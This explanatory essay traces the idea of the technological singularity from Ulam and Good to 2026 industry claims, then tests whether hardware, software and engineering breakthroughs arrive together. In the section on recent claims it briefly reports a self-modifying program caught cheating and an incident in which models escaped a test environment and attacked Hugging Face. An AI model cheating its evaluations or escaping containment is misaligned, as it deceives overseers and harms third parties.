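# The technological singularity and the assumption that breakthroughs arrive together

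## What the singularity has meant since 1958

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change becomes so fast, or so deep, that nobody can predict beforehand what life will be like afterwards. Most writers who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, usually because machines that can design better machines would outpace human engineers. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Writers on technology have used it loosely since 1958, some for a long acceleration and others for a single event. Several prominent people in the AI industry now say that the singularity has begun.

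Five terms recur in the debate. Hardware means the chips and data centres on which AI runs, measured by both quality and quantity. A household that buys a second, faster laptop gains on both measures. Software means the algorithms, data, code and training methods that turn computing power into capability. When an update lets an old phone recognise speech it used to get wrong, the software has improved and the hardware has stayed the same. Engineering automation means machines designing, testing and manufacturing physical things, including chips and factories. A small-scale example is a program that designs a replacement bracket, which a 3D printer then makes. A feedback loop is a chain in which an improvement helps to produce the next improvement of the same kind, as interest paid into a savings account earns interest the following year. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in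 which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A modest example is a coding assistant that helps its makers write a better one.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" in this sense is in one sentence of an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and no mechanism for the acceleration. The sentence does not mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

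The metaphor is odd if taken strictly, because a function has no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity. The function behaves wildly rather than growing steeply. Mathematicians use a different term, finite-time singularity, for a quantity that grows past every limit before a fixed date. Ulam was probably not being so exact. A page later, he assessed von Neumann's forecasts of politics and war. He found most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct", but the new calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

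The argument about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

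Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each new machine to find improvements large enough, and soon enough, for progress to accelerate. Good called the explosion unquestionable but did not argue that this requirement would be met.

Good was more careful about how the first such machine might come to exist. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel like the brain, was skilled in language, and was taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement. That description roughly fits the leading AI systems of sixty years later. He also expected the equipment to be expensive, estimating that at ten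 dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate a whole brain. He suggested that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, so self-improvement in his account involved hardware from the start. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Ulam's word with Good's argument. In a short column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that once people created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He made the case more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty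 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." As of October 2026, about four years of that window remain.

Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, any one of which would be enough. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users might together become so, the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and its steady improvement was the main basis for his forecast.

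He expected sufficiently powerful hardware to arrive before the software. He thought writing the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so self-aware machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Participants at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about how far off such hardware was. Most thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, a minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it, and another minority suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

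The essay also describes how the singularity might fail to happen, which many later retellings leave out. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers had been unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have very powerful machines but no way to push them further, and there would be no runaway. In this account, the whole forecast depends on automating engineering, because the hardware trend stops without it.

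Vinge thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

### Three versions, and why they conflict

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one. The schools also differ in how much they depend on several technologies advancing at once, which his short essay does not discuss.

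Steady acceleration, which Yudkowsky calls Accelerating Change, is the version associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who proposed a "law of accelerating returns". It holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. An example on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, is that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. In the strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough for a forecaster to say when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. This version requires advances across many technologies over time, but they don't have to coincide. Chips can improve rapidly in one decade and robots in the next, and overall progress still accelerates. The advances have to arrive together only if the forecaster also predicts that everything will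 be transformed around one date.

Vinge's version compares the limit of prediction to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. The core claim is that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that a future made by something smarter will differ from the present in kind. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing as well as Deep Blue. That goes too far, because a spectator who cannot predict one of its moves can still predict that it will beat a club player. Of the three versions, this one depends least on other technologies. A single breakthrough in intelligence, by any of Vinge's routes, is enough to make human forecasts unreliable, whether or not factories speed up afterwards.

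The intelligence explosion is Good's version of the singularity, and also Yudkowsky's. It rests on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, which can then produce more such technology. The strong claim adds a threshold at *k* = 1, where *k* is the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers. One improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to ten and the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.1, each round is a tenth larger than the last and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky holds that *k* would exceed one. He separately claims that the rounds would run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons.

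How much this version relies on several technologies depends on what the loop contains. If AI systems can keep finding better algorithms for existing chips, software can improve rapidly without new hardware. If every generation needs new chips, then chip design, factories and power supply must speed up too, or construction will limit the pace of each round. Good's remark about new equipment suggests the second case. Yudkowsky's phrase about the pace of transistors fits the first more easily, though he also expected nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to speed up physical production.

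Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The strong horizon claim rules out this prediction because making it amounts to guessing what a greater mind will do. The strong explosion claim also rules it out, because progress would by then be much faster than the old curve. Yudkowsky does not work through the conflict between the strong explosion and horizon claims, but they are also in tension, because a confident forecast that machines will surge to the limits of physics is a forecast about what lies beyond the horizon.

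He complained that people mashed the three into "Singularity paste". One person can hold the core claims of all three at once, but mixing them does harm when people treat evidence for one version as evidence for another. For example, a century of smooth exponential growth in computing is good evidence for steady acceleration but weak evidence about whether *k* is above one.

### Who says that it has begun

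Most of the statements from 2025 and 2026 come from people who run AI companies and gain if investors and governments believe them. They also use the word "singularity" in different ways.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He means nearly the opposite of what Vinge meant. Altman describes steady acceleration, driven by feedback loops, along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, with people getting used to each wonder and coming to expect it. He also makes predictions well past his horizon: systems with novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027, and, in the 2030s, people who still love their families and swim in lakes.

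The loops in the essay cover all three fields. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he concedes that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. The third loop is still hypothetical. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots can then run the supply chain from mine to factory, they could build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman expects software, hardware and engineering to reinforce one another, but he predicts that software will advance first and robots later.

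Reactions at the time focused on the word "gentle". Kahn (2025), in *Fortune*, accepted that Altman might be right about the event horizon but doubted that the transition would be smooth, because researchers working on a program that modifies its own code had caught it trying to cheat.

A year later Altman dropped the qualifications. In July 2026 he told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He still described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, so he meant the same version of the singularity as before. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, posted much the same words in reply to a message about recent AI advances, including an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging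 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not show a singularity. He said the models had been pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI was able to shut them down, whereas a real singularity would also require AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself. None of Yudkowsky's versions of the singularity uses this test of independence. Good's machine, for example, could obey people completely and still set off an intelligence explosion. But the escape is weak evidence for those versions too, because it shows a failure of control and doesn't measure how fast machines are improving machines. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out a further problem with Altman's usage. If the singularity arrives while daily life seems normal, people can treat each new AI capability as another sign of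 it.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously on a Stanford University podcast in 2026, saying that humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase suggests that the approach to the singularity has begun but that the singularity itself is still ahead. It does not commit him to any of the three versions, though a slope fits acceleration better than it fits a sudden break.

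The broadest claim came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026. "The singularity is here," he said, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), adding that convincing evidence had appeared that year. He pointed to AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. A Reuters dispatch, carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control. The remarks that both outlets quote are about speed, with Clark expecting science as a whole to accelerate along with AI.

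He also cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output reaches about $44 trillion in 2030, up from just under $31 trillion. That is growth of roughly 9 per cent a year for four years, far above anything in the country's recent peacetime history. It is still a finite forecast, which a strong believer in the horizon would say nobody can make. Clark's version is closest to Good's explosion, but its loop also includes science and infrastructure. Better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure lets companies build more capable AI. This loop cannot run on software alone, because it requires building physical things.

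## The claim that hardware, software and engineering break through together

Clark's loop can run quickly only if better AI, new discoveries and new infrastructure follow closely on one another. Many accounts of the singularity take this for granted. They rely on the simultaneity assumption, the idea that hardware, software and engineering automation make their decisive advances close together in time.

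To test the assumption, a forecaster needs to define a breakthrough in each field and choose how close together the three must occur. Reasonable definitions are that software breaks through when AI systems can do the work of the researchers who improve them, hardware when computing power becomes cheap enough to run such systems in large numbers, and engineering when machines can design and build chips, factories and other equipment with little human labour. The assumption holds if all three breakthroughs occur within the chosen period, for example five years. Choosing other thresholds can move the dates by decades, so a claim that the breakthroughs will arrive together means little without definitions of them.

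People who expect the breakthroughs to come close together may have any of four ideas in mind. The simplest is coincidence, in which the three fields develop separately and their breakthroughs happen to fall in the same few years. A more interesting idea is a common cause, meaning that one advance brings about the rest. The usual candidate is general machine intelligence, because a system that could do any mental work could improve software, design chips and plan factories.

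Mutual support means that progress in each field speeds up the others. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a paper by a roboticist, gives an early example. In the 1980s, circuit and computer designers replaced their drafting boards with cheap workstations, and software took over more and more of the design steps. The time to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to less than nine months. Better computers helped make better computers, yet no sudden transformation followed. Mutual support has to be strong to make three breakthroughs happen within a few years of each other.

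Compression means the advances come in sequence, but too fast for observers to tell apart. Suppose machines took over software research in 2031, chip design in 2032 and factory construction in 2034. Engineers who lived through those years could put the steps in order, while a historian working from ten-year averages would see a single event. Almost any sequence looks like one event on a long enough time scale, so a claim of compression also needs to state its time scale. Compression only describes a pattern, which a common cause or strong mutual support would have to explain.

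### The odds of a coincidence

Simple arithmetic shows how unlikely the three breakthroughs are to arrive together by chance. Suppose that each will come within the next 50 years, that all dates are equally likely, and that the date in one field gives no information about the others. Let *w* be the span within which all three must arrive, as a fraction of the 50 years, so that a five-year span gives *w* = 0.1.

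Choose one field and suppose that it comes first. Each of the other two has a chance *w* of falling in the next five years, so the chance that both do is *w*². That holds unless the leading breakthrough comes in the last five years of the period, when less time remains for the others. Averaging over that final stretch contributes *w*³/3. Any of the three fields could lead, so the total probability is

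P = 3[(1 − *w*)*w*² + *w*³/3] = 3*w*² − 2*w*³.

With *w* = 0.1 this comes to 0.03 − 0.002, or 2.8 per cent. A ten-year span raises the probability to 10.4 per cent. A forecaster who is sure that all three breakthroughs will come within 20 years gets about 16 per cent for a five-year span, because the dates have less room to spread out.

In reality, the three fields are not independent. An investment boom would probably speed up all three, and a war or a long recession might delay them all. Such influences make a cluster more likely than 2.8 per cent, but anyone who appeals to them is explaining the cluster by a common cause rather than by coincidence.

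The objection does not apply if one breakthrough causes the others, because only the first date is then left to chance. Suppose general machine intelligence arrives in year *T*, and the breakthroughs in chips and factories follow one and three years later. All three then fall within three years, whether *T* is 2030 or 2075. If the factories take 12 years instead, the three never fall within five. Whether the breakthroughs cluster therefore depends on the lags and not on *T*. Someone who thinks the longest lag is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years would put the chance of a five-year cluster at 25 per cent. That is nine times the chance of a cluster by coincidence, but still well below 50 per cent.

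People who think the breakthroughs have a common cause have good reason to expect at least some of the lags between them to be short. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) summarise a view, which they trace to Good, Vinge, Moravec and several others, that AI programs will become able to substitute for people "in almost every field, including AI research". Those fields would include hardware design and engineering as well as software. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, points out that software can be copied and can run faster whenever faster hardware becomes available. A company with one good artificial chip designer could therefore soon have thousands, whereas human designers have to be educated one at a time.

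### The common-cause argument in five premises

Singularity writers usually give only parts of the common-cause argument. The following version is a reconstruction of what the whole argument needs:

1. Machines come to match the human researchers who improve AI software.
2. Software progress then sustains itself, and continues to speed up without growing help from outside.
3. The same machines, or their close successors, can also do chip design and the engineering of physical things.
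4. The physical lags are short, so that new designs become working chips, factories and robots within a few years at most.
5. No essential task stays at human pace.

If all five hold, the decisive advances in software, hardware and engineering automation fall within a short span.

Many definitions of the singularity include only the first two premises. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the idea, defines the singularity hypothesis as an intelligence explosion among self-improving machines, and his definition does not mention factories. Someone could accept this hypothesis and still expect the physical world to change slowly, so evidence for an intelligence explosion is not by itself evidence that the breakthroughs would arrive together.

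The second premise depends on the returns to research, that is, on whether discoveries come fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, since even researchers who never tire could run short of good ideas.

The third premise extends the argument from one kind of skill to another, which is less safe than it looks. An AI system that improves software can test its work on a computer and get results quickly, but a flaw in a chip or a production line may show up only after the chip or line has been built. In Vinge's scenario for a failed singularity, this premise is in effect false.

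The last two premises differ in what causes the delay. Concrete takes time to set however clever the builder is, so it bears on the fourth premise. The fifth applies to steps such as a safety inspection that only a human official may carry out. A single slow step can delay a whole project. If machines cut every stage of building a new chip factory to a day, except for an approval that takes two years, the factory still takes at least two years.

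Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, once asked an online discussion list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, experiments on the world, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treats the list as the case against an explosion and sets out to refute it. Most of the candidates are stronger objections to hardware, software and engineering breaking through together than to an explosion in software alone. Scarce investment or slow experiments, for example, might hold up every new factory but leave programmers free to improve algorithms on existing machines.

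An argument that needs five premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because, if machines match the best software researchers, they are probably good at chip design too. Even if the argument fails, the breakthroughs could still come together in another way, for example through strong mutual support among fairly narrow tools.

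### Moravec's hardware forecasts

The five premises begin with software, whereas earlier forecasters began with hardware and expected the software to follow. Moravec worked out this older approach in the most detail.

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. By his estimate, a human retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the two figures and got 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, for a machine that could match human behaviour.

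Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at three million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the match was nearly equal. This check is weak because nobody had measured what fraction of the brain a chess player uses, so Moravec could choose one that fitted his estimate.

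He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Extrapolating from the falling cost of computing, he expected computers powerful enough for this to reach homes before 2030.

The paper's boldest claim is that AI improves at the rate at which its researchers get faster machines. Moravec points out that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, who were short of money and shared their machines, worked at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same eight years, machines learned to recognise speech and read text, and robots drove across the country. The timing suggests that faster machines drove this progress, but the 1990s also brought better learning methods, and a single period of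 stalled and then rising computer power is not enough to separate the two causes.

Moravec's teacher John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), McCarthy held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In his view, software lagged behind hardware, and faster chips would not speed up its progress.

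According to the same memoir, Moravec thought in the early 1970s that a trillion operations per second would match the brain, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to ten trillion, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. The last forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the one before, but the date hardly changed because costs had been falling faster than he expected.

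Large errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on the forecast date for hardware that matches it, provided that computing power keeps doubling. Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's final figure. At one doubling a year, that difference delays the forecast by less than eight years.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech built one in 2004 for about $6 million. The largest supercomputers passed 100 trillion in 2005, a few years sooner than he predicted in his 1998 paper. Human-level AI did not arrive with them. An Astral Codex Ten blog entry on *Hans Moravec* relays the story that he predicted human-level AI by 2010 and got only the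 processing power right. That is a little unfair, since the 2010 forecast in *Mind Children* was about the computer, but the story shows the risk of treating a forecast date for hardware as a date for intelligence.

Moravec didn't always make the mistake of assuming that hardware and software break through together. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that computers executing 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after he expected machines that powerful to be cheap. His 1998 paper also describes human abilities as a landscape that advancing computer performance is slowly flooding. Arithmetic went under first, the water had reached chess and theorem-proving, and the highest peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

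This picture is a problem for the common-cause argument. If machine abilities rise like a flood, the trigger, "general machine intelligence", arrives over decades rather than on a single date. The manual skills that automated factories need most would be among the last to arrive. Machines could master software research long before construction work.

### Allen and Kurzweil on whether software keeps up

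In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against the idea that software will be ready when the hardware is. They were criticizing Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045.

One of their essay's two arguments is that building faster machines does not produce the software to run on them. For the singularity to arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, they argue, software would have to advance as well as memory and processing power. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints passages in which they write that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". They thought that to write the necessary software, researchers would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition, which they had barely begun to acquire.

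The other argument concerns the pace of that science. Allen and Greaves, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, describe discovery as irregular, with flashes of insight between long stretches of laboratory work. They also propose a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They consider the brain an extreme case because evolution has refined each circuit individually, whereas a memory chip repeats the same transistor billions of times. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, applied the idea to cancer and macroeconomics, where research seems to make good progress until complexity slows it. A reader commented on his post that science sometimes gets simpler, since the motions of the planets looked hopelessly complicated before Newton.

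AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, outlines Allen's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. He argued that duplication would fail because even a perfect scan would not show researchers how the scanned parts behave. AI Impacts judged that the essay did not give enough evidence to settle any of this. Allen described progress as slow and much work as remaining but measured neither, so slow progress could still be enough to produce human-level software by 2045.

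Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which Kurzweil had written partly to answer the criticism that hardware was racing ahead while software was "stuck in the mud". He then defended the "law of accelerating returns" by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that individual technology projects are similarly unpredictable, while overall trends are smooth. When one technique reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find a successor grows.

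The comparison with a gas is weaker than it sounds, because physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns from anything more basic. The smooth trends that Kurzweil cites to support the law are in price-performance and capacity, so they don't address Allen's main doubt, which was about software rather than hardware.

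Kurzweil's better argument is that the brain's design is simpler than its 100 trillion connections suggest. The genome contains that design, and he put the relevant information at only tens of millions of bytes, far too little to specify each connection separately. The brain must therefore contain a great deal of repetition, including, he estimated, about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex. Experience adds much more information, but an AI system can learn from experience too.

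This answers the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it does not show that the design is easy to find. Even a short piece of information, such as the combination of a safe, can take a long time to discover. The genome also functions inside a living cell, and Kurzweil admitted that the translation from genome to brain is not straightforward.

Neither man established how fast software would advance. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes their disagreement as being about how quickly the understanding that software requires will grow. Kurzweil thought it would grow exponentially, and fast enough to keep pace with hardware. According to AI Impacts, his argument makes software development "fast" in some sense but never measures it in years or compares it with hardware, and the assumption that breakthroughs arrive together needs that comparison.

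There was already some evidence that software could keep up with hardware. The physicist Michio Kaku had listed obstacles to the singularity that year, including that hardware may grow exponentially while software advances unevenly, like basic science. Cannon (2011), in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, replied that algorithms were improving faster than Moore's law, according to a government report. That evidence concerned particular computing problems, though, and finding a faster method for a known problem is different from creating a program that can do something new.

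Another, shorter reply to Allen by the transhumanist writer Cannon, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), has held up better than most of the exchange. Cannon argued that engineers can match the brain without first understanding it, because people can model systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but the leading AI systems of the 2020s came from training large artificial neural networks on text, images and code. Their makers had no theory of human cognition, so Allen's claim that advanced software must wait for such a theory has held up badly.

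His more general claim has held up. Faster chips were not enough to produce these systems, because researchers also had to invent the networks and the training methods. The complexity brake need not be tied to the brain, and whether AI research itself gets harder as it goes on is still an open question.

### When the hardware comes first

If Allen was right and software is very late, the singularity will probably be later too. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that this delay would make it more abrupt, although it seems natural to expect a gentler one.

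*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the argument that cheap human-level hardware will probably lead to human-level AI within about two decades. The weak step is from hardware to software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) reports Shulman and Sandberg's evidence on this step. Faster machines had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and the use of large datasets, but in many fields the link between hardware and progress was weak, and better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that AI depended on rare insights that extra staff cannot hurry, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten.

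If so, hardware keeps improving while the insights are missing. By the time they arrive, there is far more computing power than a single human-level AI needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. The owners of this hardware could run many copies of the new AI at once, or run it much faster than a person thinks.

If computing per dollar doubles every *d* years and the software arrives *L* years after the hardware, the hardware surplus is a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling every two years, the price of one human-level machine buys 32 after a ten-year delay and 1,024 after a 20-year delay. A late software breakthrough could therefore produce a large workforce of artificial researchers within days.

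If the software comes early, by contrast, the first human-level AI needs the best machine its makers can afford. This leaves little computing power for extra copies, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

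Salamon used the same reasoning to explain why the transition might be rapid. She and Luke Muehlhauser developed it in a 2012 paper and called it "computing overhang". The Foresight Institute, a technology think-tank, imagined someone discovering the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run a human-level mind was already cheap and plentiful.

When there is an overhang, hardware and software breakthroughs can come 20 years apart, contrary to the assumption that they arrive together. The resulting jump is sharper than if they had been simultaneous.

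The years since 2012 allow a partial test, and they began with a large surplus of hardware. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom. That year Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 18,000 graphics processors. The hardware for a much larger neural network was available, but almost nobody was using it for that.

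Companies used up the surplus gradually, over more than a decade, because larger networks also needed more data, more money and new ways of dividing the work among many chips. In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 processors, each far faster than the cards of 2012. By then the leading companies were developing their software on nearly as much computing power as they could buy, and were ordering more.

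This record is evidence against the idea that a crucial software insight will arrive long after the hardware. AI software has improved alongside growing compute, partly because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. They use any surplus for bigger models and more experiments, rather than leaving it idle through a decade of slow software progress. The formula above assumes that human-level software needs a fixed amount of hardware, but the first version may well be so inefficient that it uses all the hardware its developers have.

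Moravec noted in 1998, however, that robot builders could separate training from use, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and cheap machines running the copies. Today's systems separate the two to an extreme degree. By a common rule of thumb, training a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in its training data, while generating a token afterwards takes about two per parameter. The computers that trained a model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as it learned from in the time the training took.

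The computers that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could in principle generate 450 billion tokens a day. A copy of the model producing 50 tokens a second, considerably faster than a person talks, produces 4.3 million a day, so the computers could run about 100,000 copies at once. Chips work much less efficiently when generating than when training, and systems that reason at length before they answer use many more tokens for each task, so the useful number might be a tenth of that or lower, but it would still be in the thousands.

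Sandberg's claim that the transition would be soft if the software came early and sharp if it came late needs a correction. He expected little spare hardware in the early case because he was thinking of the computing power needed to run a mind. If training takes far more computing power than running, the first company to train a human-level AI researcher will already own enough hardware to run thousands of copies, even if no hardware was idle beforehand.

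That surplus consists entirely of computers. The copies could immediately start work that needs only computation, such as testing a new algorithm or drafting a chip layout. If they designed a better chip, a factory would still have to make it, and no similar surplus of idle chip factories has built up over the past decade.

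## Whether technology as a whole is accelerating

According to the argument from trends, if every technology is speeding up, the gaps between breakthroughs shrink, so advances that would once have come a century apart may come within a few years. Unlike the common-cause argument, this one does not depend on one breakthrough setting off the others. Ray Kurzweil has made the most detailed case for it.

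### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so each stage takes less time. He adds that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of growth itself. In his account, progress within any one approach, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then rising steeply, then flattening as the approach reaches its limits. A new paradigm then takes over with its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to exponential or faster growth.

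Computing is his best example. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. They belonged to five successive paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept growing through every change of paradigm, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm, which he expected to end by 2019.

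The law becomes an argument for simultaneous breakthroughs when Kurzweil applies it to technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would give the 21st century about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. If the rate doubles steadily, *t* years bring (10/ln 2)(2^(*t*/10) − 1) years' worth of progress at that pace. If breakthroughs in software, hardware and engineering needed 100, 200 and 300 years' worth, the first would come after about 30 years, the second nine years later and the third less than six years after that. The gap between the first and third would shrink from 200 years to about 15, and more distant breakthroughs would come even closer together. This requires all three fields to share the acceleration. If engineering kept to the pace of 2000, its breakthrough would still take 300 years.

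*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes "three overlapping revolutions" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics treats biology as information that people can read and edit, nanotechnology would give them similar control over matter in general, and robotics mainly means AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to provide devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Such a device would be a breakthrough in engineering automation, but as of October 2026 nobody has built one.

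Kurzweil's best-known predictions are that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing as convincingly as a person, and that the singularity will come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to AI Impacts, the 2045 date comes largely from extrapolating hardware. Kurzweil estimates that a thousand dollars will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and combines this with rising annual spending on computers. He projects that by the mid-2040s, the computing power added each year will be about a billion times that of all human brains today. The calculation uses no measured trend in genetics, robots or factories.

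### The milestone chart

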